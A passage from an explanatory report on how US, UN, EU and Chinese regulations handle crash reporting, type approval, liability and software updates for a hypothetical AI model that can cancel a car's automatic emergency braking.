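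NHTSA's Standing General Order makes crash reporting compulsory. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, companies must mainly report crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and which killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A crash can therefore be reportable even if the system handed over control just before impact. In 2026 NHTSA sought approval to reinstate the collection of these reports for three years, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported keeping reporting mandatory.

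The order covers crashes, so if the model wrongly cancels braking and the result is only a near miss, the company need not report it to the regulator. Crash reports can also be incomplete. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its early reports on the San Francisco crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

US courts decide who pays for a crash mostly under state law on negligence and defective products. An injured person could sue the carmaker, the company operating the car and perhaps the model's supplier, and the contracts between those companies may determine who bears the final cost. A person who was supposed to supervise the car can also share the blame, but a driverless car has no such driver. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. In 2025 a Florida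 jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and the driver responsible for the rest.

### UN rules and the European Union

The EU requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and vans, and UN Regulation 152 sets out the technical tests. A national authority must approve each vehicle type before sale, whereas US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation 152 is more lenient than the US standard in two ways. At its higher test speeds, it allows a collision at reduced speed. It also allows manufacturers to let drivers switch AEB off, provided this takes at least two deliberate actions and the system turns back on each time the car starts.

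Regulation 152 provides a slightly clearer basis than the US standard for letting a model cancel braking. The system may abort braking once the danger has passed, and the manufacturer must design it to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. A model that correctly identifies a shadow as the cause of the braking would serve that purpose. The regulation does not justify releasing the brake while a child is still in the road, and the approval authority can examine how the electronic system guards against such a release.

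On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international regulation for them. The rules come in two parallel texts. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals, such as EU members and Japan. The other text, a global technical regulation, is for a wider group that includes the US and China, and it takes effect in each country only once that country turns it into national law. Countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so Regulation 185 cannot be in force before the end of 2026.

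The new rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring in service, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Sidley, authorities could ask for demonstrations or further tests if the evidence is weak. Passing a few track tests would therefore not be enough for a model that cancels emergency braking. The manufacturer would have to defend the model's rate of wrongful cancellations, and the 30,000 emergencies calculated earlier indicate roughly how much evidence that would take.

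Monitoring is also broader than in the US. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences and fit vehicles with a system that records safety-relevant data. Whether a wrongful cancellation without a crash counts as significant will depend on the definitions and how authorities apply them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the first version of the regulation leaves out remote assistance, and its treatment of deactivation and data storage needs improvement.

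Under the EU's AI Act, an AI safety component in a car can count as high-risk, but the Act leaves cars to the existing vehicle rules, and almost none of its high-risk duties apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take those duties, which include logging, accuracy and human oversight, into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The oversight duty is meant to suit the system's risks and autonomy, so it does not call for a person to approve each use of the brakes. The supplier of a general-purpose language model has separate duties under the Act, such as giving documentation to companies that build on the model.

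A new EU directive on liability for defective products applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Carmakers and suppliers of defective components can be liable even if they were not negligent. A carmaker also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

The directive gives companies a strong reason to keep good logs. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court can presume that the product was defective. The court can do the same if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a model released a required emergency brake and the carmaker could not produce the record, the court could have both grounds for presuming a defect.

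### China

China's national standard GB 39901-2025 makes AEB compulsory for passenger cars and light goods vehicles from January 2028. It replaces a recommended standard from 2021 and, like Regulation 152, tests for unnecessary reactions as well as braking. A model that cancels the brake would again have to pass as part of the complete system. The tests would be no better than the American ones at catching a mistake that occurs once in hundreds of emergencies.

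In February 2025 China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the authorities before releasing them, and not to use updates to conceal defects. A carmaker would therefore have to notify the authorities before using an update to give a model new power over the brake. The requirement could also delay the release of a corrected model, which is another reason to build in a way to withdraw that power without new software, and to clear this method with the authorities beforehand.

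In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays responsible. The draft included track and road tests, driver monitoring and data recording, and would apply to new models from January 2027.

Responsibility for a crash depends partly on whether the car had a driver. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, a driver who is at fault is liable. If the car is fully driverless, its owner or manager compensates the victim first, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. A robotaxi company that suspected the braking model would have to prove the model was defective and caused the crash, and would need the log to do so.
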